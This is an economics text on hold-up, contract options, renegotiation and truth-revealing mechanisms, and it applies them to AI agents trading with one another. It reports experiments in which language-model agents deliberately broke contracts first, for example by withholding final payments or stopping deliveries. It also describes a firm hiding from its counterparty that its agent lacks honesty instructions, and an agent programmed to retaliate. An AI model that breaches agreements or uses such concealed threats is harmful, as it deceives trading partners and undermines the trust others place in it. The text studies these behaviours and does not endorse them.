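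None of the negotiated contracts included an optional clause for shortfalls or other contingencies. The models added such clauses when the researchers prompted them to, but this barely improved the contracts' coverage or the chance that the parties could fulfil the contracts. The effort of drafting does not explain the failure, nor does ignorance of the risks, which the caterer knew about from the start. Easy drafting is therefore not enough, at least for these models. An agent also has to see which clause would help and set the other terms to match.

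### Keeping the contract

To separate drafting from performance, Sajja and colleagues wrote 180 contracts themselves and had the models carry them out with programmed partners. This gave 4,860 games, including some between two programmed players for comparison. No court or platform enforced the contracts. One type of partner kept its side of the deal until it saw the other side break theirs. Against this partner, the models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role.

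GPT-5.6 Sol reached the 90% as a customer, typically by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. It ended with an average of 366, compared with 344 for a programmed customer that kept the contract. The results for caterers were more mixed:

| Caterer | Broke the contract first | Average profit | Profit without gains from weeks in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 53.9 | 41.1 |
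| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 54.7 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 40.7 | 39.5 |
| Programmed caterer | 2.8% | 49.0 | 49.0 |

Bad luck with ingredients sometimes made even the programmed caterer fail, but it does not explain most of the models' breaches. The models broke contracts about as often when the terms were 95% likely to be achievable as when they were 55% likely, and extra contingency clauses did not help. In one game, a Claude caterer delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then deliberately stopped. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94% of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56% of caterers'.

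The researchers had told the models only to maximise their own payoff, so it made sense to withhold a final payment that nobody could enforce. When the researchers also prohibited breaking the contract first, or told the models that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate of such breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. But with both additions, customers' payoffs fell towards those of the programmed customer, and caterers earned substantially less than the programmed caterer. A firm that wants higher profits would therefore have a reason to leave these instructions out, and its trading partner could not tell from the contract whether it had.

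The models were better at protecting themselves. When a partner broke the contract first, they stopped cooperating in at least 89.5% of games, although the Claude caterer lost an average of 19.6 before it stopped cooperating with a customer that never paid. The main patterns also held when the story was about hotel cleaning or AI hosting and the underlying numbers stayed the same.

The three models are no longer the newest, and newer ones may plan better for shortfalls. The simulation also ruled out communication after signing, so a caterer whose costs had doubled could only deliver at a loss or break the contract. Agents on an open network could renegotiate the price.

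## Hold-up and renegotiation

Renegotiation means replacing agreed terms with new ones by mutual consent. It might have saved the deal for a ContractSim caterer whose costs had doubled. But a party can also engage in what economists call hold-up, demanding new terms when nothing has changed except that its partner has already spent money.

Holden and Malani recount in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (2019) that the actor James Gandolfini threatened mid-production to stop filming *The Sopranos* unless HBO raised his pay from $400,000 to $800,000 an episode. HBO agreed because a halt would have been too costly.

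Hold-up can occur only when one party has made an investment it can't recover, the investment is worth more with its current partner than with anyone else, and the parties have either left the price open or can still change it.

### Why a foresighted supplier does not invest

In the aquarium deal, adapting the tool costs the supplier 8 and raises its value to the buyer from 10 to 22. Suppose the parties have not signed a contract, and the buyer names a price after seeing the tool. We can again reason backwards from the last move.

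1. The buyer offers 1 for an adapted tool, and the supplier accepts, because it has lost the 8 either way.
2. The buyer can predict this, so it offers 1 whether the tool is worth 22 to it or only 10.
3. The supplier would end with -7 if it adapted the tool and with 1 if it didn't, so it doesn't.

The buyer ends with 9 and the supplier with 1, for a total of 10. Adapting the tool would have given them a total of 22 - 8 = 14. The buyer's power to set the price therefore hurts the buyer as well. If it could bind itself to pay 11 for an adapted tool, it would end with 11 and the supplier with 3.

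Even with equal bargaining power, the supplier won't adapt the tool, because it pays the whole cost of adaptation but gets only part of the benefit. If the two sides split the tool's value evenly, the supplier gets 5 for a plain tool and 11 for an adapted one, but adaptation costs 8, which leaves it with only 3. More generally, a supplier that gets a share s of any extra value adapts the tool only if s × 12 ≥ 8, so it needs at least two-thirds.

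Hold-up can discourage both sides from investing. Holden and Malani illustrate this with invented numbers for a deal in which Apple buys phone glass from Corning. Apple can spend 5 to raise the value of the glass from 32 to 40, and Corning can spend 5 to cut its production cost from 16 to 10. If both invest, they gain 40 - 10 - 5 - 5 = 20 in total. But if they later renegotiate the price and split the gains from the investments evenly, Apple gets back only 4 of the 5 it spent and Corning only 3. Expecting this, neither invests, and the total gain is 32 - 16 = 16.

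### Which investments tie an agent to one partner

An investment is specific to a partner if it would lose much of its value when that partner left. Making an agent compatible with A2A is not specific, because the supplier can then deal with any organisation that supports the standard. Building a connector to one client's private stock database is specific, because the connector is useless without that client. Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on chosen examples) can be either. A model fine-tuned to read invoices has many possible buyers, but one fine-tuned on a single client's product codes has few.

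Stored context can also be specific to one client. After a year of work, an agent may have records of which substitutes a client accepts and who approves its orders. If the client spent that year explaining its business and cannot export the records, the client is the one exposed to hold-up. If starting again with another agent would cost the client 30, the current agent can raise its price by almost 30. The agent would have less bargaining power if the client had a right to export the records, and might have less if the client owned them.

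Many investments are only partly specific. Suppose a second aquarium would pay 4 for the adapted tool. Under an even split, the supplier now gets this 4 plus half of the remaining 18, or 13 in all. After paying 8, it has 5 left, the same as for a plain tool. The supplier will therefore adapt the tool if its resale value is above 4.

Cheaper software work may also reduce the problem. With an even split, the supplier gets 6 of the 12 in extra value, so it would adapt the tool if an AI agent could do the work for less than 6. But cheaper work doesn't help a client that already depends on its supplier's records.

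### General Motors and Fisher Body

The most famous alleged case of hold-up involves General Motors (GM) and Fisher Body. In 1919 GM agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian argued in 1978 that the agreement protected Fisher's investment in equipment for GM's cars but left GM exposed when demand for closed cars grew unexpectedly fast. Fisher could profit from using too much labour, because an extra $100 in wages would have raised the price by $117.60. They also said that Fisher refused to build its plants next to GM's, and that GM escaped the hold-up by buying the rest of Fisher in 1926.

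Ronald Coase replied in 2000 that the facts did not support this story. GM had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919, and Fisher did build plants near GM's. Coase found no sign that Fisher had deliberately used inefficient methods. Klein continued to defend the hold-up explanation.

The arithmetic of the aquarium deal doesn't depend on what happened at GM, but the dispute bears on how common hold-up is. Coase thought the need for future business usually stops firms from exploiting their partners. That need is weaker for an agent that expects to deal with a supplier only once, especially if its operator can restart it under a new name.

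### Three contracts for the tool

The aquarium and the supplier could sign a contract before the supplier spends its 8. Since the price cannot depend on the fit, which is unverifiable, they could fix a single price or give the aquarium an option, which is the right but not the duty to buy at a stated price.

| Contract | Supplier's profit if it adapts | Supplier's profit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
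| Sale at a fixed price of 15 | 7 | 15 |
| Option to buy at 15, with no other sale allowed | 7 | 0 |
| Option to buy at 15, after which the buyer may offer less | -7 | 1 |

Under the fixed price, the supplier saves the 8 and delivers the plain tool. The buyer would then pay 15 for something worth 10, so it refuses to sign.

The option in the second row works because the buyer's choice depends on a fact that the court cannot see. The buyer will pay 15 for a tool worth 22 but not for one worth 10, so the supplier makes a sale only if it adapts the tool. The option price must be above 10, or the buyer would take the plain tool too, and below 22, or the buyer would never use the option. Any price in that range also covers the supplier's cost of 8.

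In the third row, the buyer could let the option lapse and then make a final offer of 1. The supplier would accept because it would already have spent its 8. It can foresee this, so it doesn't adapt the tool.

### Why it matters who benefits

*Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting* (Hausch and Che, 1999) distinguishes selfish investments, which benefit the investor directly, from cooperative ones, which benefit the investor's partner. Adapting the aquarium's tool is cooperative because it raises the tool's value to the buyer. According to Vercammen's summary of their result in *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs*, a contract is worth nothing if the investment is purely cooperative and the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate.

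The aquarium example shows roughly why. Suppose a contract requires the supplier to deliver a tool for a fixed payment. The supplier can claim that payment whether or not it has adapted the tool, and adapting it doesn't change the supplier's delivery cost. The supplier can gain from the extra 12 in value only by bargaining for a share. If it gets half, it receives 6 for an investment of 8, just as it would without a contract.

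Now suppose the 8 pays for a selfish investment that cuts the supplier's production cost from 14 to 2, while the tool is worth 20 to the buyer either way. Without a contract, a buyer that names the price offers just enough to cover production, so the supplier loses its 8. With a fixed price of 17, the supplier earns 17 - 14 = 3 if it doesn't invest and 17 - 2 - 8 = 7 if it does. The buyer can ask for a lower price, but the supplier can refuse and enforce the contract.

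Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995) showed that an option for the seller can also protect such investments, even when the parties can renegotiate. The seller decides whether to deliver, and the payment depends only on delivery, which the court can verify. A seller that gets 17 for delivering and nothing otherwise again keeps the full saving from lower costs. The option would not protect the aquarium's cooperative investment, because the supplier could deliver a plain tool and still collect the money.

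Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) studied fixed-price contracts backed by ordinary legal remedies. Under specific performance, either party can insist that the other carry out the contract. Under expectation damages, a party may break the contract if it compensates the other for the profit lost through the breach. With the right terms, these contracts can lead the seller to make an efficient selfish investment even though the parties renegotiate once they know what the trade is worth.

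The best remedy changes when the investment is cooperative. *Contract Damages and Cooperative Investments* finds that expectation damages encourage no such investment. In the aquarium deal, they would give the supplier the promised 15 whether or not it had adapted the tool. Reliance damages, which repay what a party spent because it relied on the contract, would cover the 8 only if the supplier had spent it. The paper also finds that reliance damages can lead to the efficient result if the parties can renegotiate.

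For software work, a record of computing charges might prove what the supplier spent, even when nobody could prove the fit. But a supplier that expects to be repaid for whatever it spends may spend too much. Holden and Malani note that reliance damages carry this risk.

### An option that does not lapse

The buyer can safely decline the renegotiable option because the supplier has to accept whatever the buyer offers next. If the option instead stayed open after a failed negotiation, the supplier could refuse an offer of 1. The buyer would then pay 15 for a tool worth 22 rather than go without it. Since the supplier can foresee this, it has no reason to accept 1.

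Buzard and Watson (2009), in *Contract, Renegotiation, and Hold Up*, found that this kind of solution depends on who takes the step that completes the trade. If one party invests and the other takes that step, a contract can fully solve the hold-up problem, even for a cooperative investment. Earlier models did not show this because they treated trade as something the court carries out, so a party's own choice could not work as an option.

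*Hold-Up and Durable Trading Opportunities* (Watson and Wignall, 2010) shows the difference with two examples. In the first, a designer makes a logo and the client decides whether to put it on its website. Anyone can check the website, so the contract can require payment if the logo appears, and the client will use only a logo that is worth the price. In the second, an advertising agency designs an advertisement and puts it up on its own billboard. If the contract pays the agency for putting it up, the agency can put up a bad advertisement and still collect. The aquarium deal resembles the first example, because the supplier adapts the tool and the buyer decides whether to install it.

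Watson and Wignall show that an option can work even if the parties can trade at any later date. But with a simple open-ended option, the buyer may also hold out because it expects the supplier to give in, and the supplier may give in because it expects the buyer to hold out. They show that a contract whose terms change over time can rule out this outcome. In *Simple efficient contracts in complex environments*, Evans (2008) also finds that an option that never expires can support efficient investment, but only because negotiations can end in several ways and the parties can make the outcome depend on who invested.

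Economists disagree about whether the buyer's threat to hold out is believable. In the aquarium deal, refusing to buy the adapted tool at 15 would cost the buyer 7 and also hurt the supplier. Lyon and Rasmusen argue in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation in Complex Environments* (2001) that an influential model of contract failure depends on such threats, and that a simple buyer's option works without them. Wickelgren replies in *The Limitations of Buyer-Option Contracts in Solving the Holdup Problem* (2007) that hold-up returns if bargaining can last long enough and the parties value money now more than money later.

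A platform could easily offer an option that never expires, but two agents might still settle into the outcome where the supplier gives in.

### People and AI agents in the same game

Theory predicts that a renegotiable option will not protect the supplier, but people often invest anyway. In *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) ran a laboratory experiment with 960 people, using the same amounts (8, 10, 15 and 22). In October 2026, Yao and colleagues reported how the AI models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played the same game.

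The researchers wrote 96 business scenarios and tripled all the amounts in half of them. They told each agent to maximise its principal's profit and said that the two sides would never deal again. Claude sold to GPT, GPT sold to Claude, and GPT sold to a copy of itself. The table shows how often both parties took part and the seller adapted the product.

| Terms | Predicted to adapt? | People | AI agents |
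|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | No | 41.5% | 0% |
| 15 mentioned as a non-binding reference price | No | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price of 15 | No | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option at 15, no renegotiation | Yes | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option at 15, renegotiation allowed | No | 67.2% | 0% |

The agents' choices matched the theory throughout. Under the fixed price, every AI buyer refused to sign, whereas 46 of the 64 human pairs signed. The renegotiable option raised human investment by about 26 percentage points but made no difference to the agents.

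Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the increase among people may occur because a contract serves as a reference point, an idea developed by Oliver Hart and John Moore. A seller whose contract mentions 15 may feel entitled to about that much and reject an offer of 1, even though it loses money by doing so. If the buyer expects this, it offers more, and investing becomes less risky. A general taste for fairness does not explain the increase, because the buyer can set the price after the seller invests whether there is no contract or a renegotiable option, so a fair-minded buyer should treat the seller equally well in both cases.

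Other experiments with people support this explanation. *Reference Points in Renegotiations* (Bartling and Schmidt, 2012) found that sellers asked for price increases 45% lower when renegotiating a contract than in an equivalent negotiation without one. *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2014) found that contracts still acted as reference points when people could make informal agreements and revise the terms.

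Yao and colleagues found no such effect among AI sellers. They told each of 768 new sellers that it had already adapted the product and that the buyer was offering either 1 or half the cost of the work. Every seller accepted, whether or not it had a contract that named a price of 15. One Claude seller explained that "rejecting buys no future leverage" because the two sides would not meet again.

The researchers also tested whether sellers were too pessimistic about buyers. No seller in the main games had adapted a product without the binding option, so those games could not show what a buyer would pay for such a product. When the researchers told new buyers that the seller had already adapted the product, none offered more than 1 for a product worth 22.

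Buyers that continued from their own earlier conversation were sometimes more generous. Claude offered at least 8 for an adapted product in 11 of 64 cases without a contract and in 3 of 64 with the renegotiable option. But adapting cost 8 and raised the average offer by at most 1.43.

The pattern held across many changes to the instructions, including leaving out the order to maximise profit, describing the deal in plain business language without payoff formulas, and no longer saying that it was a one-off. A third model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, behaved much the same way. Across all these versions, 5,194 sellers decided without the protection of a binding option, and only two adapted. One of them, a DeepSeek seller, expected to receive the full 22 but was offered 1, accepted, and lost 7.

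### When the numbers or the roles change

An agent might pass this test by following a simple rule instead of working out the consequences. With the original numbers, a seller would make the right choice under the binding option if it adapted whenever the option price exceeded the cost of the work. Adapting whenever that price exceeded the value of the plain product would also give the right choice. Yao and colleagues therefore chose new numbers for which both rules fail.

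In one case, adapting the product cost the seller 8 and raised its value to the buyer from 14 to 42, and the option price was 10. The price exceeded the cost, but the buyer would pay 10 even for the plain product, so adapting would only reduce the seller's profit from 10 to 2. In another case, adapting cost 30 and raised the value from 17 to 63, and the option price was 21. The buyer would buy only the adapted product, but the seller would lose 9 by adapting it. In other cases, the option price was so high that the buyer would never buy.

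Of 185 sellers that would have lost money by adapting, 184 declined. The exception was a Claude seller that expected the parties to renegotiate a very high price, although the contract ruled this out.

The researchers then let the seller make the final offer. This reversed the result for trades without a contract, and all 192 sellers adapted the product. A seller can ask 21 for an adapted product worth 22 and earn 21 - 8 = 13, but it can earn at most 10 from a plain one.

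With a renegotiable option at 15, none of the 192 sellers adapted. If the seller adapts, the buyer uses its option instead of paying 21, and the seller earns only 15 - 8 = 7. If the seller doesn't adapt, the buyer declines to pay 15, and the seller can then ask about 10 for the plain product. A standard clause meant to encourage investment can therefore prevent it by capping the price of good work, depending on who makes the last offer.

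These results come from a narrow setting. The parties met once, one side made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the agents could not send each other free-form messages. The instructions also stated every fact that makes hold-up possible. In a real negotiation, a supplier could ask for a deposit, refuse an offer and wait, or warn other suppliers. The human results came from a separate experiment with different instructions and incentives, so the measured difference between people and agents is approximate. Still, the findings give a supplier little reason to assume that a clause that works with human buyers will protect it from a profit-seeking AI buyer.

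### Can the parties forbid renegotiation?

The binding option protected sellers because the rules of the game allowed no later sale. Two firms can write the same rule into a contract, but US courts do not enforce clauses that forbid all future changes, and the parties can agree to drop such a clause. Once the option has lapsed, both the buyer and the supplier prefer a sale at 1 to no sale.

Courts could instead uphold honest changes and reject those obtained through hold-up, but they would have to tell the two apart. In one case that Holden and Malani cite, a contractor digging a cellar unexpectedly hit rock, and the court upheld a higher price. The facts are often less clear. In the *Alaska Packers* case, a company agreed in San Francisco to pay fishermen $50 for the season plus two cents per salmon. Once in Alaska, the fishermen refused to fish unless the company raised the $50 to $100.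 The company agreed but later contested the increase. The fishermen won at trial but lost on appeal. Later research found evidence of both hold-up and unexpected problems with the nets.

In the aquarium deal, the buyer lets the option lapse, as the contract permits, and the supplier then accepts a new offer, so there may be no change to the contract for a court to reject.

Some contracts control renegotiation instead of forbidding it. Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Patrick Rey proposed one such design in 1994, and Holden and Malani apply it to Apple and Corning. The contract lets Corning insist on selling five-sixths of the order for a total of 23⅓, and lets Apple make one final offer for the whole order.

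If Corning invests, its production cost for the guaranteed sale falls by 5/6 × 6 = 5, which exactly covers the investment. Apple then offers 25 for the whole order, which gives Corning the same profit as the guaranteed sale. Apple keeps any further gain, so it also has a reason to invest. Each side ends with 10, so the total is again 20.

This works only if the offer is final. If Apple can make a second offer after Corning rejects the first, Corning may hold out for more, and Apple no longer keeps the full return on its investment. A large penalty for making a second offer could prevent this, but a court might refuse to enforce it. The parties also have an incentive to agree to cancel the penalty.

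### A penalty built into code

Holden and Malani, who were both consultants to a blockchain start-up when they wrote the paper, propose a self-executing contract that carries out the penalty without a court. It would work as follows:

1. Both parties sign the code and put enough money under its control to cover the penalty.
2. The code monitors their accounts and messages for a forbidden offer or sale.
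3. If it detects one, it sends the penalty to randomly chosen accounts and publishes the keys, so that anyone can take the money.

The money goes to strangers because a payment between the parties would distort their incentives or give them something else to bargain over. A court could not easily reverse the payment. If it ordered the other party to pay compensation of D instead, the code could offset this by raising a penalty from 100 to 100 + D.

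For the aquarium's tool, the code would have to penalise any sale after the option lapses. The buyer could gain up to 22 from such a sale, so a penalty just above 22 would deter it if the code detected every such sale. If the code detected only half of them, the penalty would have to exceed 44, and the buyer would have to set aside that much for a deal worth 15.

Such a lock also prevents useful renegotiation. Suppose the aquarium's plans change with probability q, making the adapted tool worth only 12. The buyer won't pay 15 for it, and the code blocks a sale at a lower price. The expected total gain is then 22 × (1 - q) - 8. Without the lock, the supplier doesn't adapt the tool and the total is 10, assuming that the plain tool keeps its value. The lock is therefore better only if q is below about 18%. Holden and Malani accept this trade-off and recommend banning all renegotiation only when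 hold-up would cause the larger loss. Their code would also penalize honest mistakes, such as an agent sending an unfinished draft of an offer.

The parties might also comply with the original contract but undo its effect with a second one. Suppose the buyer pays the agreed 15 for the adapted tool but also buys another product from the supplier, normally priced at 20, for 6. The discount of 14 leaves the supplier no better off than if it had sold the tool for 1.

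Holden and Malani reply that the code could penalise any second deal between the parties, but this would also block honest trade. The code could instead penalise only a second deal at a lower price, but a lower price may simply reflect lower costs. A more elaborate contract could set rules for all their later trades, although it would need reliable information about costs.

If the code really blocked every later sale, the supplier could refuse to give the discount. The buyer would lose 7 by letting the option lapse, so its threat to do that would not be credible. The greater danger is a sale that the code cannot recognise. After the option lapses, a sister company of the aquarium could buy the tool under another description for 1. If the tool were software, the supplier could send another copy from an account that the code does not monitor.

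Holden and Malani acknowledge that some banks may not give the code access to accounts and that the code cannot hear in-person conversations. They expect the access problem to shrink as more accounts become connected. A platform could log every message between two agents and block forbidden offers, but the aquarium's manager could still telephone the supplier.

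## Whether parties can be made to reveal what a court cannot see

A court can't verify whether the aquarium's tool fits, but the buyer and the supplier both know. A contract could require one of them to report whether it fits and make lying unprofitable. *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) showed that such contracts can carry out almost any rule for what happens in each case, in at most three stages, provided the parties can pay each other in something like money.

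### A report that the other side can challenge

Suppose the buyer and the supplier sign this contract before the supplier decides whether to adapt the tool:

1. The buyer sees the finished tool and reports its value. If it reports 22, it buys the tool for 18.
2. If it reports 10, the supplier can accept or challenge the report. If the supplier accepts, the buyer pays 6.
3. If the supplier challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 5 and may then buy the tool for 16. If it buys, the supplier receives the fine as well as the price. If it declines, there is no sale, the supplier also pays 5, and both fines go to a third party.

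The enforcer needs to know only what the buyer reported, whether the supplier challenged the report, and whether the buyer bought. A platform can record all of this. The table shows what each side gets, before subtracting the supplier's cost of adapting the tool.

| What happens | Buyer, if the tool is worth 22 | Buyer, if it is worth 10 | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer reports 22 | 4 | -8 | 18 |
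| Buyer reports 10, no challenge | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| Buyer reports 10, supplier challenges, buyer buys | 1 | -11 | 21 |
| Buyer reports 10, supplier challenges, buyer declines | -5 | -5 | -5 |

Suppose the tool is worth 22 but the buyer reports 10. If the supplier challenges the report, the buyer loses the fine whether or not it buys, so it buys at 16 and ends with 1 instead of -5. The supplier can foresee this, so it challenges and gets 21 instead of 6. The buyer can foresee the challenge, so it tells the truth and ends with 4 instead of 1.

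If the tool really is worth 10, the buyer would not pay 16 for it. A false challenge would leave the supplier with -5 instead of 6, so it accepts the report.

The supplier therefore earns 18 - 8 = 10 if it adapts the tool and 6 if it doesn't, so it adapts. The buyer gets 4 in either case, and nobody pays a fine.

The price of 16 works as a test because it is between 10 and 22, so only a buyer that has understated the value will pay it. The fine must also be large enough that lying costs the buyer more than telling the truth. Here lying costs 16 + 5 = 21 and telling the truth costs 18. With a fine of 1, lying would cost only 17, so the buyer would lie.

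The binding option at 15 is simpler and would also lead the supplier to adapt the tool. But a challenge scheme can set a different price for each of many possible values.

### Why unforeseen events might not matter

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, used such schemes to question the foundations of the theory of incomplete contracts. Their main argument has four premises:

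1. Once an event has happened, both parties know what each possible outcome is worth to each of them.
2. When they sign, they can foresee what payoffs may arise and how likely these are, even if they can't describe the events that would produce them.
3. Both parties reason backwards, and each relies on the other to do so.
4. They can commit themselves not to renegotiate.

If these premises hold, the parties can generally do as well as if they had described every event in advance. Their contract specifies payoffs, and they fill in the physical details later.

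In a simple case, a buyer will need one particular good, worth 10 to it, but nobody can say at signing which one. The contract lets the seller describe a good later. The buyer then accepts it and pays 10, or rejects it and pays nothing. Only the right good will sell, so the seller offers that one, and an advance payment can divide the gain between them. In harder cases, one party describes the available actions and what each is worth to both sides, and the other can challenge a false description.

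Parties can't be made to reveal some facts. Maskin and Tirole imagine a product that turns out blue if the supplier worked hard and red if it didn't, although nobody cares about the colour. A contract that mentioned colours could pay the supplier for a blue product. If nobody foresaw the colours, no later scheme can make the parties reveal the colour, because it doesn't affect what either side wants. But Maskin and Tirole find that virtually none of the standard models of incomplete contracts depend on facts like this.

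Economists had used gaps in contracts to explain why it matters who owns an asset. If a clever contract can make those gaps harmless, that explanation needs another basis.

The premise that parties can forecast their payoffs well is open to doubt. Tirole's *Incomplete Contracts* (1999) discusses the tension between assuming that parties are fully rational and assuming that they find it costly to write contracts. Maskin concedes that people may lack this foresight, and suggests that limited rationality might better explain incomplete contracts.

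### Renegotiation after a challenge

If the buyer declines to pay 16 for an adapted tool worth 22 to it, the tool remains unsold and both sides would gain from a new deal. Suppose the buyer can make a final offer of 1, which the supplier accepts.

A buyer that has lied now ends with 22 - 1 - 5 = 16 if it declines, compared with 1 if it pays 16 for the tool, so it declines. The supplier would get 1 - 5 = -4 from challenging, compared with 6 from accepting the false report, so it doesn't challenge. The buyer therefore pays 6 for any tool, and the supplier has no reason to adapt it.

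The supplier's fine causes a similar problem. If the buyer received a large enough fine, it would gain by making a valid challenge fail, so the money has to go to a third party. But as Maskin points out, the parties would rather split the money than give it to an outsider. In 1999, Ilya Segal and, separately, Oliver Hart and John Moore published models with so many possible events that these schemes are no better than no contract when the parties can renegotiate.

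Maskin and Tirole reply that rational parties could bind themselves by registering their contract publicly and carrying it out before an arbitrator. They could also agree that if either produces evidence of a second contract, the other must pay it a large penalty. With a penalty of 30, a buyer that secretly bought the tool for 1 would risk losing more than it gained, because the supplier could reveal the deal. Hart pointed out to them that the parties might trade through a middleman, so the clause would have to cover such arrangements too.

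Their other reply is that renegotiation does much less harm when the parties dislike risk. Instead of paying a fixed fine after a failed challenge, the supplier can face a coin toss that decides whether it pays the buyer a large sum or receives the same sum. Suppose the supplier has 100 and values money by its square root. A toss for 100 leaves it with either 200 or nothing, which is as bad for it as losing 50 for certain, because 0.5 × √200 = √50. A buyer that is indifferent to risk gains nothing on average from the toss, so it has no reason to make a valid challenge fail.

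The toss must happen as soon as the buyer declines, before the parties can cancel it. Maskin suggests the buyer could press a key on a computer that draws the result immediately. The parties could still try to cancel the toss before the buyer decides. After a valid challenge, the supplier would refuse, because it expects the buyer to buy and cancelling the toss might change that. After a false challenge, the supplier would want to cancel, but if the stakes are high enough, it would have to give up so much to do so that it would regret the challenge.

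### Small errors in what the parties know

The schemes also require each party to be sure of the facts and sure that the other knows them. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues showed in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (2012) that even tiny errors in this knowledge can stop the parties from telling the truth.

Suppose the tool is equally likely to be worth 10 or 22. The supplier misjudges its value about once in a hundred times, and the buyer about once in ten thousand. Now suppose the supplier believes the tool is worth 22, but the buyer reports 10. If the supplier expects the buyer to be honest, it will conclude that the mistake is probably its own. Under one pattern of errors from the paper, it would put the chance that the tool is worth 22 at only 0.5%.

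Accepting the buyer's report gives the supplier 6. Challenging it gives the supplier 21 if the buyer then buys and -5 if the buyer declines. The supplier should therefore challenge only if it thinks the chance of a purchase is at least 11/26, or about 42%. If it thinks the chance is 0.5%, it accepts the report. The buyer can foresee that a supplier that trusts its reports won't challenge them, so it lies.

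Letting the parties randomise doesn't bring them close to truth-telling either. Under another pattern of small errors, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer always reports the low value and the seller never challenges.

Aghion and colleagues prove that multi-stage schemes have this weakness whenever the rule they carry out lacks a property called Maskin monotonicity. A rule has this property if it keeps its chosen outcome whenever the facts change in a way that makes no party rank that outcome lower. When the tool's value rises from 10 to 22, a sale at 6 becomes no less attractive to either side, so a rule with this property would have to keep the price at 6. But a contract that rewards adaptation has to raise the price. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, still treats Aghion and colleagues' proof as the main negative result on multi-stage schemes.

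### People who punish a fair challenge

People often don't behave in these schemes as the theory predicts. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, tested one in which a seller could make a costly effort to raise a product's value. Buyers typically understated the value slightly. When challenged, they declined about 80% of the offers to buy at the test price, even though accepting would have earned them more. Sellers came to expect this and seldom challenged small lies.

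Most pairs abandoned the scheme when they could. In separate tests, only 35% of pairs kept a version that gave the buyer a stronger reason to tell the truth, and only 36% kept a version with a smaller fine.

The researchers think that buyers were retaliating. By the time a buyer decides whether to decline, it has already paid its fine, so retaliating costs it little. In the aquarium's contract, a buyer that has lied gives up 6 by declining, while the supplier loses the 21 it would have received and pays 5, for a total loss of 26. The buyer therefore gives up 23 cents for each dollar the supplier loses. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2016) reports estimates from the earlier experiment which suggest that people will give up between 17 and 46 cents to make the other party lose a dollar.

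Their own experiment made retaliation much more expensive, at 60 cents per dollar. After a lie, buyers and sellers then mostly did what the theory predicted, but 30.8% of buyers with a high-value product still reported a low value. Many feared that the seller would challenge them even if they told the truth. Lying fell sharply when the researchers ruled out challenges to high reports, as the aquarium's contract does.

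Ruling out challenges to high reports still left many lies when the information was imperfect. In the original scheme, which allowed those challenges, lying rose by 15 to 25 percentage points when each side's information was only 90% or 95% accurate. Buyers lied about as often with 99% accuracy as with 95%.

A better design can reduce retaliation. In a later paper, *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) developed a scheme that takes people's wish to retaliate into account and achieves high rates of truth-telling and efficiency.

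### What AI agents might change

There appears to be no published test of a challenge scheme with language models, so any prediction has to rely on related experiments.

Retaliation may be less of a problem with AI agents. In the hold-up games that Yao and colleagues ran, every seller accepted a low offer when rejecting it would have cost money. A buyer that reasoned the same way after a fine would pay 16 for the adapted tool. Buyers also closely predicted what sellers did, on average putting the chance that the seller would adapt at 99% under the binding option and at most 5% under the other terms. AI buyers might therefore be less afraid than human buyers that a truthful report would lead to a challenge.

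The contract should still leave a clear gap in payoff between the right choice and the wrong one. In one version of the game, Claude sellers lost nothing by rejecting an offer of 0, and they rejected it in 21 of 65 cases. In the aquarium's contract, the buyer loses 6 by making the wrong choice after a challenge.

A principal could also build retaliation into its agent. Suppose the aquarium instructs its agent never to buy after a challenge. If the supplier believes this, it won't challenge, and the aquarium gets a tool worth 22 for 6. The supplier can't read the agent's instructions, but it will accept a false report if it thinks the chance that the agent has such orders is above 58%. Software can be programmed to carry out this threat even when a human buyer might give in.

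Good backward reasoning also doesn't guarantee good forecasts. Yao and colleagues told their agents what every outcome was worth, but in ContractSim costs and deliveries were uncertain, and agents sometimes signed deals that were worse for them on average than walking away. Maskin and Tirole's premise about foresight may therefore fail even for agents that reason backwards well.

Renegotiation remains a problem, because an agent that reasons backwards will see the gain from a new deal after the buyer declines. The coin toss might not help either, because an agent whose only goal is to maximise average profit is indifferent to a fair toss, however high the stakes. For the toss to work, the agent's principal would have to instruct it to avoid risk, and the other side would have to believe that the principal had given that instruction.

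Better reasoning doesn't solve the problem of small errors either, since the problem arises even when both parties reason perfectly. Better information might help, because if both agents received the same sensor reading, neither would have to guess what the other had seen. But the platform could usually receive that reading too, and then the price could depend on it directly.

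## Who should control the assets and the access

The parties can agree in advance who controls the assets they will both need, such as an account, a database or a trained model, even if a payment can't depend on how well a tool fits and schemes for revealing the fit are too fragile to rely on. A residual control right is the right to decide what happens to an asset in situations the contract doesn't cover.

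Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), and later Hart and John Moore (1990), built on this idea a theory in which owning an asset means holding the residual control rights over it. If the parties disagree about something the contract doesn't cover, the owner can keep using the asset and the other party can't. The owner therefore has a better outside option and can bargain for a larger share of the gain. Expecting this, the owner invests more beforehand and the other party invests less.

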